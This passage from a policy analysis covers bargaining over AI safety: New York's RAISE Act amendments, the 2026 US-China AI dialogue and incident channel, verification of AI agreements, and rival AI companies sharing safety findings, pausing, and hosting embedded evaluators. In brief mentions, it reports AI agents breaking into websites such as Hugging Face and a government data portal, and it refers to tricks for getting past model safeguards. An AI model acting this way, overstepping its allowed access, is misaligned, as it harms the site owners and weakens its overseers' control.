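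The sponsors kept their promise even though they now had a reason to break it, a potential commitment problem. Gounardes himself introduced the Senate's amending bill in January, and the Assembly passed it on 11 March. There was no formal way to enforce the deal, but it held because the two sides could expect to make many more. Hochul had used chapter amendments on roughly one bill in seven, and a legislature that broke one such deal could expect her to veto the next bill instead.

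The amendments still came slightly late. The June text entered into force on 19 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that the amendments reached Hochul the next day and that she signed them on 27 March. New York therefore had the stricter law for eight days, at least formally. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's law.

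### Who could afford to let the date pass

| Negotiation | Date | Default rule | Who gained from delay | What regulators did not know | What changed late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Elections of June 2024 | No AI Act | Governments and developers that wanted fewer rules | What the rules would cost startups | Two levels of duties for general-purpose models |
| Code of practice | 2 May 2025, with duties from 2 August | Duties begin without a code, and the Commission may issue common rules | Developers, but they lost time to prepare | Which developers would refuse to sign | Fundamental rights left the main list of risks |
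| Omnibus | 2 August 2026 | High-risk duties begin | Supporters of the original duties | How many companies were ready | Fixed dates replaced a conditional delay |
| RAISE Act | 20 December 2025 | June text becomes law unless the governor vetoes it | The governor, until the bill arrived | Whether she would really veto it | The 72-hour limit and higher fines for repeat violations returned |

A default rule can determine who has to offer something, even if the final terms are the same. Suppose a light set of rules costs companies €20 million and is worth €70 million to a regulator, while a strict set costs them €80 million and is worth €100 million. If the default is no rules, the regulator has to offer benefits worth at least €20 million to get companies to accept the light set. If the default is the strict set, the companies have to offer benefits worth at least €30 million, because the regulator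 gives up that much by accepting the light set.

The omnibus roughly fits this pattern. The side that wanted to postpone the duties needed a new law, and the one that passed also banned nudifier apps. But many supporters of a delay probably wanted that ban too, so it is weak evidence that they made a concession to get the delay.

Control over when a deadline starts can matter as much as the default rule. The RAISE Act formally reached Hochul 180 days after it passed, and the real bargaining then took ten days. In New York the legislature usually sends a bill when the governor's office asks for it. Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul let the bill wait to get as much as possible from both sides. If the legislature had sent it in June, the ten-day limit would have expired before most of the lobbying and before Trump's order. California would not have passed SB 53 by then, so Hochul would have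 had no ready-made text to replace it with.

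## Negotiating when neither side can inspect the other: the United States and China

Unlike legislators in Brussels and New York, the United States and China negotiate over AI safety without legal deadlines or a court that could enforce an agreement. If they fail to agree, each keeps building its own systems. Neither government loses anything obvious by waiting another month, so most of the time pressure has come from the dates of their leaders' summits.

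### From Geneva to Shenzhen

| Talks | What set the date | What the governments agreed | Where they wrote it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | A promise from the leaders' summit of November 2023 | Nothing beyond the exchange of views | Separate statements, no joint text |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Joe Biden's last meeting with Xi Jinping as president | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' summaries |
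| Beijing, May 2026 | Donald Trump's visit | To start a dialogue on AI | China's foreign ministry confirmed it at a briefing |
| New York and Washington, 20 to 24 September 2026 | Xi's visit to the White House | The dialogue, a channel for AI incidents and another round in November | Both governments' texts, in different words |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | A summit of Asia-Pacific leaders | By the American account, human involvement in military decisions | Nowhere |

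After Geneva, the American side reported that it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese side reported that it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. Biden left office without a second round. The two governments did better with the nuclear statement, which both published in almost the same words. But the promise was narrow, and the United States had already made it alone in its 2022 nuclear policy review, so it required no new concession from Washington.

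In May 2026 the two governments described the same result differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a "protocol", mainly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Five days later, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, a Chinese spokesman said the leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue between governments, and he talked about developing AI as well as governing it. The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) that Xi would visit Washington in the autumn, which gave officials their next deadline.

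The two governments made little public use of the time in between. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, four days before the White House summit, mainly to discuss trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, at the end. After the summit, each government published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American text established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, with another exchange "by November". The Chinese text established an "AI Dialogue", with another exchange "in November". The White House also claimed both sides had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese text did not use it.

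A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said that time had been very tight, so the texts had little detail and the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. This explanation appears in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. It is the most direct evidence that a summit date shaped the result, though it comes from one unnamed person on one side.

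The accounts differ most over Shenzhen. On 20 November, the day after the leaders met, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving more than one version of the promise. In one, humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in another, no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. If a general ordered an attack and a drone then picked its own targets, that would break the first version of the promise but perhaps not the other.

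The Chinese summary in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention military AI. In it, Xi says only that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the military agreement. The leaders may well have agreed on it during the talks, but the only public evidence is one American official's description.

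### The round due in November

As of 17 November, the two governments had not announced a separate date for the next exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 gave the date as 27 November in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* and reported that officials were preparing the round through the existing trade talks.

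Neither government appears to have published an account of a meeting on that day, so it is unconfirmed whether the round took place. They may still have held it, since a reader could easily have missed the one sentence about AI after the New York talks, and a second low-key meeting could have attracted even less attention.

Washington could argue that the Shenzhen summit met the American wording, "by November", since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. But Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the summit, still described the next round as planned for November. If the month passed without a round, nothing would change by default, and neither side would lose a contract, face a fine or come under a stricter law.

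### A warning channel without rules

The incident channel is the most practical result of the 2026 talks. Bessent described it as a direct way for either government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. Some have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow.

Nobody has publicly defined a serious incident. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash would count, and "who sits at each end". Two months after the announcement, EconoTimes found no public answer to either question, and nothing about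 what a government should do after receiving a warning.

Chinese commentators have noted the same gaps. The 玉渊谭天 commentary asked how soon a government must report, what information it must share and what should happen if it fails to report. It also pointed out that the two countries first need to agree on a definition of a major risk.

Experts worry most about an accident that looks like an attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar break-in at sensitive infrastructure was not deliberate.

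A phone line doesn't solve this on its own. Suppose an American company's agents break into a Chinese power company during a test. Washington estimates a 40% chance that Beijing will notice. If Beijing notices and has heard nothing from Washington, there is a 5% chance that it will mistake the break-in for an attack and retaliate, causing $10 billion of damage. Keeping quiet therefore has an expected cost of $200 million.

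If Washington sends a warning, Beijing is certain to learn of the break-in, so the warning helps only if it lowers the chance of a mistaken retaliation below 2%. If Beijing partly believes the warning and the chance falls only to 2.5%, the expected cost rises to $250 million, and Washington would have done better to say nothing. A government that really had attacked would also claim it was an accident, so Beijing has good reason to doubt Washington's assurance. Washington would have to add evidence, such as records of what the agents did and proof that the company had shut them down. Those records might also reveal how the company builds its agents or which weaknesses the agents found.

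The warning can also come late, because a government usually has to hear about the incident from a company first. The State Department learned of the Anthropic model's first visa application about five months after the event. Even a perfectly staffed channel could not have warned China of a similar incident any sooner.

The channel may also fail when the two governments most need it. China cut off direct military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*. The AI talks run through the officials who handle trade, so a trade dispute could disrupt them too. A separate technical office on each side would be less exposed to trade disputes, although political leaders could still tell their office not to answer.

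Even so, incident reporting is one of the easier places to start. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* and concluded that countries could soon cooperate on reporting without sharing sensitive details. They focused mainly on Latin America, where governments are not racing each other to build the strongest models, so their conclusion may be too optimistic for the United States and China.

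### How chip controls entered the talks

Washington restricts the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy, and Beijing wants it to stop. The governments have mostly discussed these restrictions separately from AI safety. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested in May that separate meetings would improve the atmosphere.

In November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on exporting advanced chips and on Chinese companies renting them remotely. According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so Bessent's department was leading the AI dialogue with China while drafting the restrictions that China most disliked. A few days earlier, China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) had criticized the United States for calling for cooperation on AI while limiting exports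 to China.

Neither government has described a trade of chips for safety promises, but China had a reason to keep the summit friendly. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argued in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that Beijing needed to stop a "spiral" of new export controls. A trade truce was also due to expire in January. Agreeing to a general sentence about human control of AI would have been an easy way to show goodwill.

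American chips may also be losing value as a bargaining tool. China can buy Nvidia's H200 with a licence, but Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were developing their own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. If he is right, China's outside option is poor but improving, and permission to buy an H200 will be worth less in each later round.

### Why inspection can make a deal worse

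To move beyond general promises, the two sides would need verification, a way to check that the other side's claims are true and that it is keeping its promises. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) explain why verification is hard even when both sides want a deal. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help their government attack or overtake the country they are inspecting. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would reveal too much for the inspected country to accept.

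In an invented example, each side gains 10 from a limit on AI training that both respect. A side that secretly breaks the limit gains 16 if it isn't caught and 0 if it is, because the deal then collapses. Cheating yields more on average unless the chance of being caught is at least 37.5%. Inspection also exposes the inspected side's secrets, which lose their value whether or not that side cheats.

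| Access | Chance of catching a cheat | Loss from exposed secrets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images only | 10% | 0 | Cheating is worth 14.4, so both sides cheat |
| Sealed records from a sample of chips | 50% | 3 | Cheating is worth less than honesty, and each side gains 7 |
| Free access to code, models and buildings | 90% | 14 | Nobody would cheat, but each side would lose 4, so neither signs |

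The deal depends entirely on whether the method in the middle row exists. If it doesn't, the two sides cannot make a deal, even if they trust each other's intentions today.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms races involving Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq's leaders had reason to fear that inspectors looking for banned weapons would also learn things that could help the United States strike at the regime.

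Arms control worked better when each side could count the other's weapons without learning much else about them. The first American-Soviet limits on missiles, in 1972, covered launchers that satellites could see. Under a later treaty, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design.

AI offers fewer convenient things to count. A missile silo is hard to hide and takes a long time to build, but a company can copy or change an AI model soon after the inspectors leave. Each thing an inspector might check also exposes something valuable:

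- Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes many questions and answers. A developer can use the answers to train a cheaper imitation, a technique called distillation, and the Trump administration has accused Chinese companies of doing exactly this to American models. The results would also show how close the two countries are, which can make a race riskier.
- Counting the chips in a Chinese data centre would show whether any of them came from smugglers. The government asking for the count is the one that restricts those chips, and it is already investigating suspected smuggling.
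- Visiting a data centre could show whether a large training run is under way. But the same building may hold a company's code and its customers' data, and perhaps military work.

The two countries could refuse the same inspection for different reasons. The country that is ahead has more designs that an inspection could expose, while the country that is behind may have more to lose if the inspection reveals how weak it is or how it gets around the controls.

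### Checking more while revealing less

Researchers are looking for methods that would fit the middle row of the table. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system for detecting forbidden training runs:

1. While a chip is training a model, its built-in software occasionally saves a record of the weights, in a form that an inspector can later retrieve.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights.
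3. The inspector compares the chips' records with the developer's account. The system aims to keep the models, the data and the training settings confidential.
4. Governments track who buys advanced chips, so that nobody can build up a large secret supply.

An inspector would not have to check every chip. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and a forbidden run uses 5,000 of them. If the inspector picks chips at random, the chance of finding at least one from the forbidden run is:

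1 − 0.95ⁿ

where n is the number of chips checked. Ten chips give a 40% chance, which is just enough to deter cheating in the invented example, and 60 give a 95% chance. If the run used only 1,000 chips, the inspector would need to check about 300 to be equally sure. These figures assume that the records are genuine and that the inspector can choose from all the chips. A secret data centre would never be in the sample.

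The records are only as trustworthy as the chips that make them. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip it had designed for China, so Beijing would be unlikely to trust records made by an American chip. Washington would have the same doubts about Chinese chips, and American inspectors will depend on those chips more if China switches to them.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore described six largely independent approaches that do not all depend on the chip maker, from security features in the chips to separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. If one failed, another might still detect cheating. But the researchers cautioned that nobody had yet built or thoroughly tested many of these technologies, so a negotiator preparing for a summit a few weeks away cannot yet rely on them.

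They would also do little to verify the promise Bessent described after Shenzhen. To check whether a person approved a military operation, an inspector would have to look inside the other side's command system, which is among the last things either government would open. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

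### Floating ideas through unofficial talks

When officials propose something new, they reveal to the other side what they are willing to accept, and they may look weak at home if it refuses. Academics and former officials can raise the same idea in unofficial talks, which diplomats call "Track Two", and a government that dislikes the response can say it never proposed the idea.

Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told NPR that after military talks broke off in 2022, the Americans used unofficial meetings to suggest how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. They then negotiated the details officially, and in November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to restart the talks.

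The evidence on the 2024 nuclear statement is weaker. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who defended Anthropic's limits on military AI, has taken part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts. He said the statement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" on that subject. Shanahan was in a position to know, but participants tend to think their meetings mattered, and he did not identify a draft or phrase from the unofficial talks that ended up in the official text. The statement also suited both governments for other reasons. It required nothing new of Washington, and Biden had little time left to secure a result with Xi. The unofficial talks may have made the statement easier to agree on without being the reason the leaders agreed.

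Unofficial talks are especially useful for sharing private information. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people speak more candidly in them because they do not have to reach a public consensus. She took part in several such talks on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 and heard a "sense of shared vulnerability". Shanahan had noticed Chinese participants becoming more willing to admit that their country was behind in some areas. A Chinese official would find it hard to admit this in official negotiations, because it would weaken China's bargaining position.

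The same deniability limits what the talks can achieve. If a professor suggests a definition of a serious incident, the other side cannot tell whether the professor's government would accept it. Some participants told NPR that the Trump administration was less engaged with these talks than earlier administrations, which makes it harder to judge what the US government would accept. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in unofficial economic talks with China, said such talks can "buy time" and prepare the ground but will not solve the biggest problems on their own.

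Technical experts from both countries could still save officials a lot of work before the next summit. They could separately decide which of ten past incidents, such as the break-in at the Australian portal, should have triggered a warning. The cases on which they disagreed would show officials what they still had to settle, and neither government would have to reveal anything about its models.

### A first step, or promises too vague to break

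The 2026 results may be about as much as two rivals can manage when trust is low. The 2024 statement covered only nuclear weapons. By September 2026 the two governments had named senior officials to lead a dialogue and agreed to warn each other about accidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected them to compare ways of testing models before release, although China's public summary did not list that topic. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought cooperation could start with small exchanges of nonsensitive technical information. He considered an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future, so comparing the 2026 results with a full treaty would be unfair.

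A less generous reading is that the leaders needed something to announce at each summit and chose promises that nobody could accuse them of breaking. In May they agreed to launch the dialogue, and in September they agreed to establish it. In Shenzhen, they did not put their broadest promise in writing. Trump's own position is also unclear. Fox News reported that he had said both leaders wanted regulation, but in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Like the White House Accord, these promises fit Fearon's account of deals that nobody expects to enforce.

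Haste explains only part of the vagueness. The Chinese side may well have run out of time in September, with four days between the New York talks and the summit. But the governments had another eight weeks until Shenzhen, which should have been long enough to name an office at each end of the channel. Distrust, or a preference for avoiding commitments, seems to explain that delay better. However, they had planned to work out the details at the November round rather than at the leaders' summit, so that round's result would be a fairer test than the summit was.

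As of late November, the first-step reading was plausible for the warning channel but hard to defend for the military promise. A promise to keep humans involved provides little assurance if nobody can check it and one side has not even published it. It also has a commitment problem, since either side would be tempted to drop the human if its rival's weapons were reacting faster. A warning channel needs much less trust, because it can prevent a mistaken retaliation even between governments that expect to go on spying on each other.

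Either government could easily check whether the channel works by sending a test message and seeing whether someone answers. The test would give an immediate result without revealing secrets about anyone's models. Washington and Moscow tested their Cold War hotline every hour.

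## Agreements among rival AI companies to share safety findings and slow down

Rival AI companies should find it easier to check on each other than the US and Chinese governments do, because they can sign enforceable contracts and let the same outsiders into their offices. In 2026 several shared safety findings, and two let independent evaluators work inside their companies. They also discussed slowing down, but by the end of November had announced no joint limit on the pace of development.

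### What a company gains and loses by sharing

Suppose companies A and B have each found a flaw that also affects the other's models, such as a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. A warning lets the other company fix its model, which lowers that company's chance of a serious accident by 10 percentage points. An accident costs the company responsible $500 million. It also costs its rival $200 million, because customers lose trust and governments tighten the rules for everyone. The warning is therefore worth $50 million to the company that receives it and $20 million to the one that sends it. The sender bears about $8 million in legal risk and embarrassment, so it gains about $12 million overall.

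Some safety findings also reveal how to make AI more capable. For example, a method for keeping AI agents under control during training may show a rival how to train better agents. Suppose sharing the method moves $40 million of profit from the sender to the receiver.

| What the companies do | Finding reveals only a flaw | Finding also reveals capability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | Neither gains | Neither gains |
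| Only A shares | A gains $12 million, B gains $50 million | A loses $28 million, B gains $90 million |
| Both share | Each gains $62 million | Each gains $62 million |

If the finding reveals only a flaw, each company gains $12 million by sharing, whatever the other does, so both share. If it also reveals capability, each does better by keeping quiet, whatever the other does. Both then keep quiet and gain nothing, although each would have gained $62 million if both had shared.

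A company benefits from sharing on its own if:

p × c > k + L

Here p is the fall in the rival's chance of an accident, c is what a rival's accident costs the sender, k is the sender's legal and reputational cost, and L is the value of the lead the sender gives away. In the example, L must be below $12 million.

Legal risk can also stop a company from sharing. If k rises above $20 million, the company will not share even a simple flaw. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called that summer's break-in at Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company facing such a lawsuit has to consider whether a finding it sends to a rival could become evidence.

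Rivals can do better if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose each has a new finding every quarter and stops sharing for good once it catches the other withholding one. Withholding a finding earns $90 million once, while continued sharing earns $62 million every quarter. Sharing is then better for any company that values next quarter's money at more than 31% of this quarter's. But a company that hears nothing can't tell whether its rival found nothing or withheld a finding.

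A company with a clear lead has less reason to share safety findings. Suppose sharing a finding costs the leader $40 million by shrinking its lead, but costs the follower only $5 million. The follower gains $7 million on balance by sharing, so it shares anyway. The leader earns $55 million if it receives the follower's findings without sharing its own, but only $27 million if it shares too. The follower could threaten to stop sharing, but doing so would cost it $7 million a quarter.

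Anthropic faced a similar choice over the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on two grounds: the evidence was commercially sensitive, and it could speed up other developers. The example assumes that sharing always makes rivals safer, so it leaves out the danger of speeding them up. If a finding would make rivals faster and less safe, p is negative, and even a company with no lead to protect should keep it secret.

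### What companies share in practice

Rival AI companies share safety findings mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that the agreement covers flaws in models, attempts to break into or tamper with them, and "capabilities of concern", such as skill at cyberattacks. Members may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. This restriction should reduce how much of its lead a company gives away by sharing, but it is hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns how a rival solved a problem can't forget it.

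In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of tricks for getting past safeguards, and better safety protocols. The Forum gave no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how much the members share or hold back. Most of its examples resemble the simple flaw in the table. None describes a company telling rivals what its unreleased model could do, although the agreement covers dangerous capabilities.

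The agreement does not cover launch dates, computing power or the pace of development. It does not require members to share any particular finding, and the public does not see what they exchange. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members, although the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers.

The Forum also wants governments to ensure that sharing a finding doesn't trigger a duty to report it, because it argues that companies will otherwise share less. This is probably true, but the exemption would need limits, or a company could discuss a serious incident with its rivals and never tell a regulator.

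Companies have a stronger reason to share when they face a common opponent. *Frontier Model Forum*, a business-advice article citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models. Sharing these methods protects each company's lead.

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published the results of their own safety tests on models the other had already released. Such tests reveal fairly little that a paying customer couldn't discover, so rivals can agree to them more easily than to sharing access to a model still in training.

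### Pausing alone and pausing together

A company can pause on its own. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. It began releasing Astra in early September. A company that has just had an accident gains a lot from fixing the cause, so a short pause can be worthwhile even if its rivals carry on.

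Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it changed the promise so that it would pause only if it was also significantly ahead of its competitors, Semafor reported. The change is easy to defend, since a careful company that stops in a close race may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But the new promise doesn't apply in a close race, which is when race models predict that a well-informed leader will cut corners. Anthropic also can't be sure how far ahead it is, because its rivals use their strongest models internally before releasing them.

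A company could instead promise to pause if its rivals do. If two companies are a month apart and both follow Anthropic's February rule, neither will pause, but both could pause if each had promised to match the other.

A matching promise only works if each company can check on the other. Suppose a two-month pause by both would leave each company $300 million better off, but a company that pauses while its rival carries on loses $700 million. A company that can't check should join only if it thinks there is more than a 70% chance that its rival will keep its word. If it could discover a breach within a week and resume work, it would lose only about $80 million, and a 22% chance would be enough. This calculation ignores the company's own temptation to cheat, which quick detection would also reduce.

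Nobody can yet quickly check whether a company has slowed down. METR spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data, longer than the two-month pause in the example. Its estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models was also so uncertain that METR could have missed a moderate slowdown. An evaluator could more easily see whether a company had stopped a particular training run, so a first agreement might do better to cover large training runs than the overall pace of progress.

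### The talks over pace in 2026

The Decoder reported that in June Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block dangerous models. Rivals would not have needed to trust each other, because the same rule would have applied to all of them.

The following month, leading AI companies signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that strong competitive pressure kept them from slowing down alone, according to Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ*. This fits the example of the two-month pause, but it is also a convenient belief for a company that does not want to slow down.

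On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", with a three-step plan:

1. Each company lets independent evaluators work inside it, with access similar to an employee's.
2. The companies coordinate the pace of progress.
3. Governments cooperate on it worldwide.

Anthropic committed to the first step, which it could take alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same and wrote that his company did not need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption. Elon Musk's post, "Dario is right", did not commit xAI to anything specific. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns.

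Outside the companies, President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed a slowdown, and China's state media attacked it. In his essay, Amodei had written openly about slowing China's progress and widening the American lead, and *China Daily* presented the plan as a response to Chinese competition. That part of the essay may have made the third step harder, since China's government has little reason to join a pact meant to keep China behind.

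OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already holding their own talks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report, cites OpenAI's policy chief Chris Lehane as saying the talks had been going on for several weeks. They seemed to be about cooperation on safety, not a joint slowdown. The three companies were also reportedly working on an industry body to set standards.

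In the White House Accord of 29 September, the six companies then made part of the first step a shared promise by pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But the Accord did not require the employee-like access that Amodei and Altman had promised. It was always unlikely to limit the pace of development, because the president who sponsored it had dismissed the case for slowing down as a "hoax".

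### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the six signatories have since let evaluators in. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work, and on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators.

The case for letting outside evaluators work inside a company is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo benefits from more access, but the incident supports its argument, since the agents mostly ran on an internal research model.

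The parties bargained mainly over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over this, although Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic now has three levels of access, with METR at the highest and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, at the lowest.

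| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with office space, company hardware and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic has no veto but can redact narrow categories, and METR can object publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, limited to agreed questions, models and periods | Two reports, from which OpenAI can redact evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable |
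| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who study the inner workings of models during training | Will publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI also agreed to let METR examine its largest reinforcement learning run and choose what to focus on. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.

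The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that evaluators should be able to interview staff privately. Apollo's terms are more restrictive than that proposal. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has selected, although it can suggest names. It can't publish what they tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which is useful, but OpenAI may never select an employee who has bad news to share.

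The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that these terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI linked the assessments to the Accord and did not mention the promise. If OpenAI keeps using the Accord as its standard, the six-company agreement will have let it avoid a stronger commitment. But OpenAI calls this a first phase, and the terms could still improve.

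Evaluators' independence is another weak point because each company chooses its own evaluators. An evaluator that insists on better terms risks losing the work to a more accommodating one. METR can more easily refuse poor terms because donations fund it and it takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. According to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

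Even so, METR has published conclusions unfavorable to its host, Anthropic. It had begun a separate assessment of the company before the September promise. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. It also concluded that the public version of the August risk report understated how much the company had sped up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If a promise to pause depends on such a threshold, an outsider's view of whether the company has crossed it could matter more than any access rule.

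METR works inside both companies, so in theory it could tell each whether the other was keeping a promise to pause, but the current terms don't provide for that. Anthropic normally withholds its model architecture because evaluators may also work for rivals, and METR's team there can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The companies would have to agree on a very short message METR could pass on, such as whether a rival had stopped its largest training run.

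### Does competition law stand in the way?

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, restricts agreements in which competitors limit their output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pact to slow AI development as such an agreement, and that existing legal protection for joint research only partly covers such pacts. Amodei therefore hoped for a government exemption.

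ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on 21 September that subscribers had sued the four companies (SpaceXAI is another name for xAI). They say the companies' agreement to slow down dates from the July letter and makes their paid plans less valuable. The subscribers accept that safety may require a pause, but want each company to take responsibility for its own models.

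Officials and former officials doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies could use it to keep out smaller ones. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that antitrust law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety.

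Kanter's argument is convincing for most safety findings. In a 2014 policy statement, the two federal competition agencies told companies that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to cause problems. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. OpenAI evidently agrees, since Lehane said the company needed no waiver for its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

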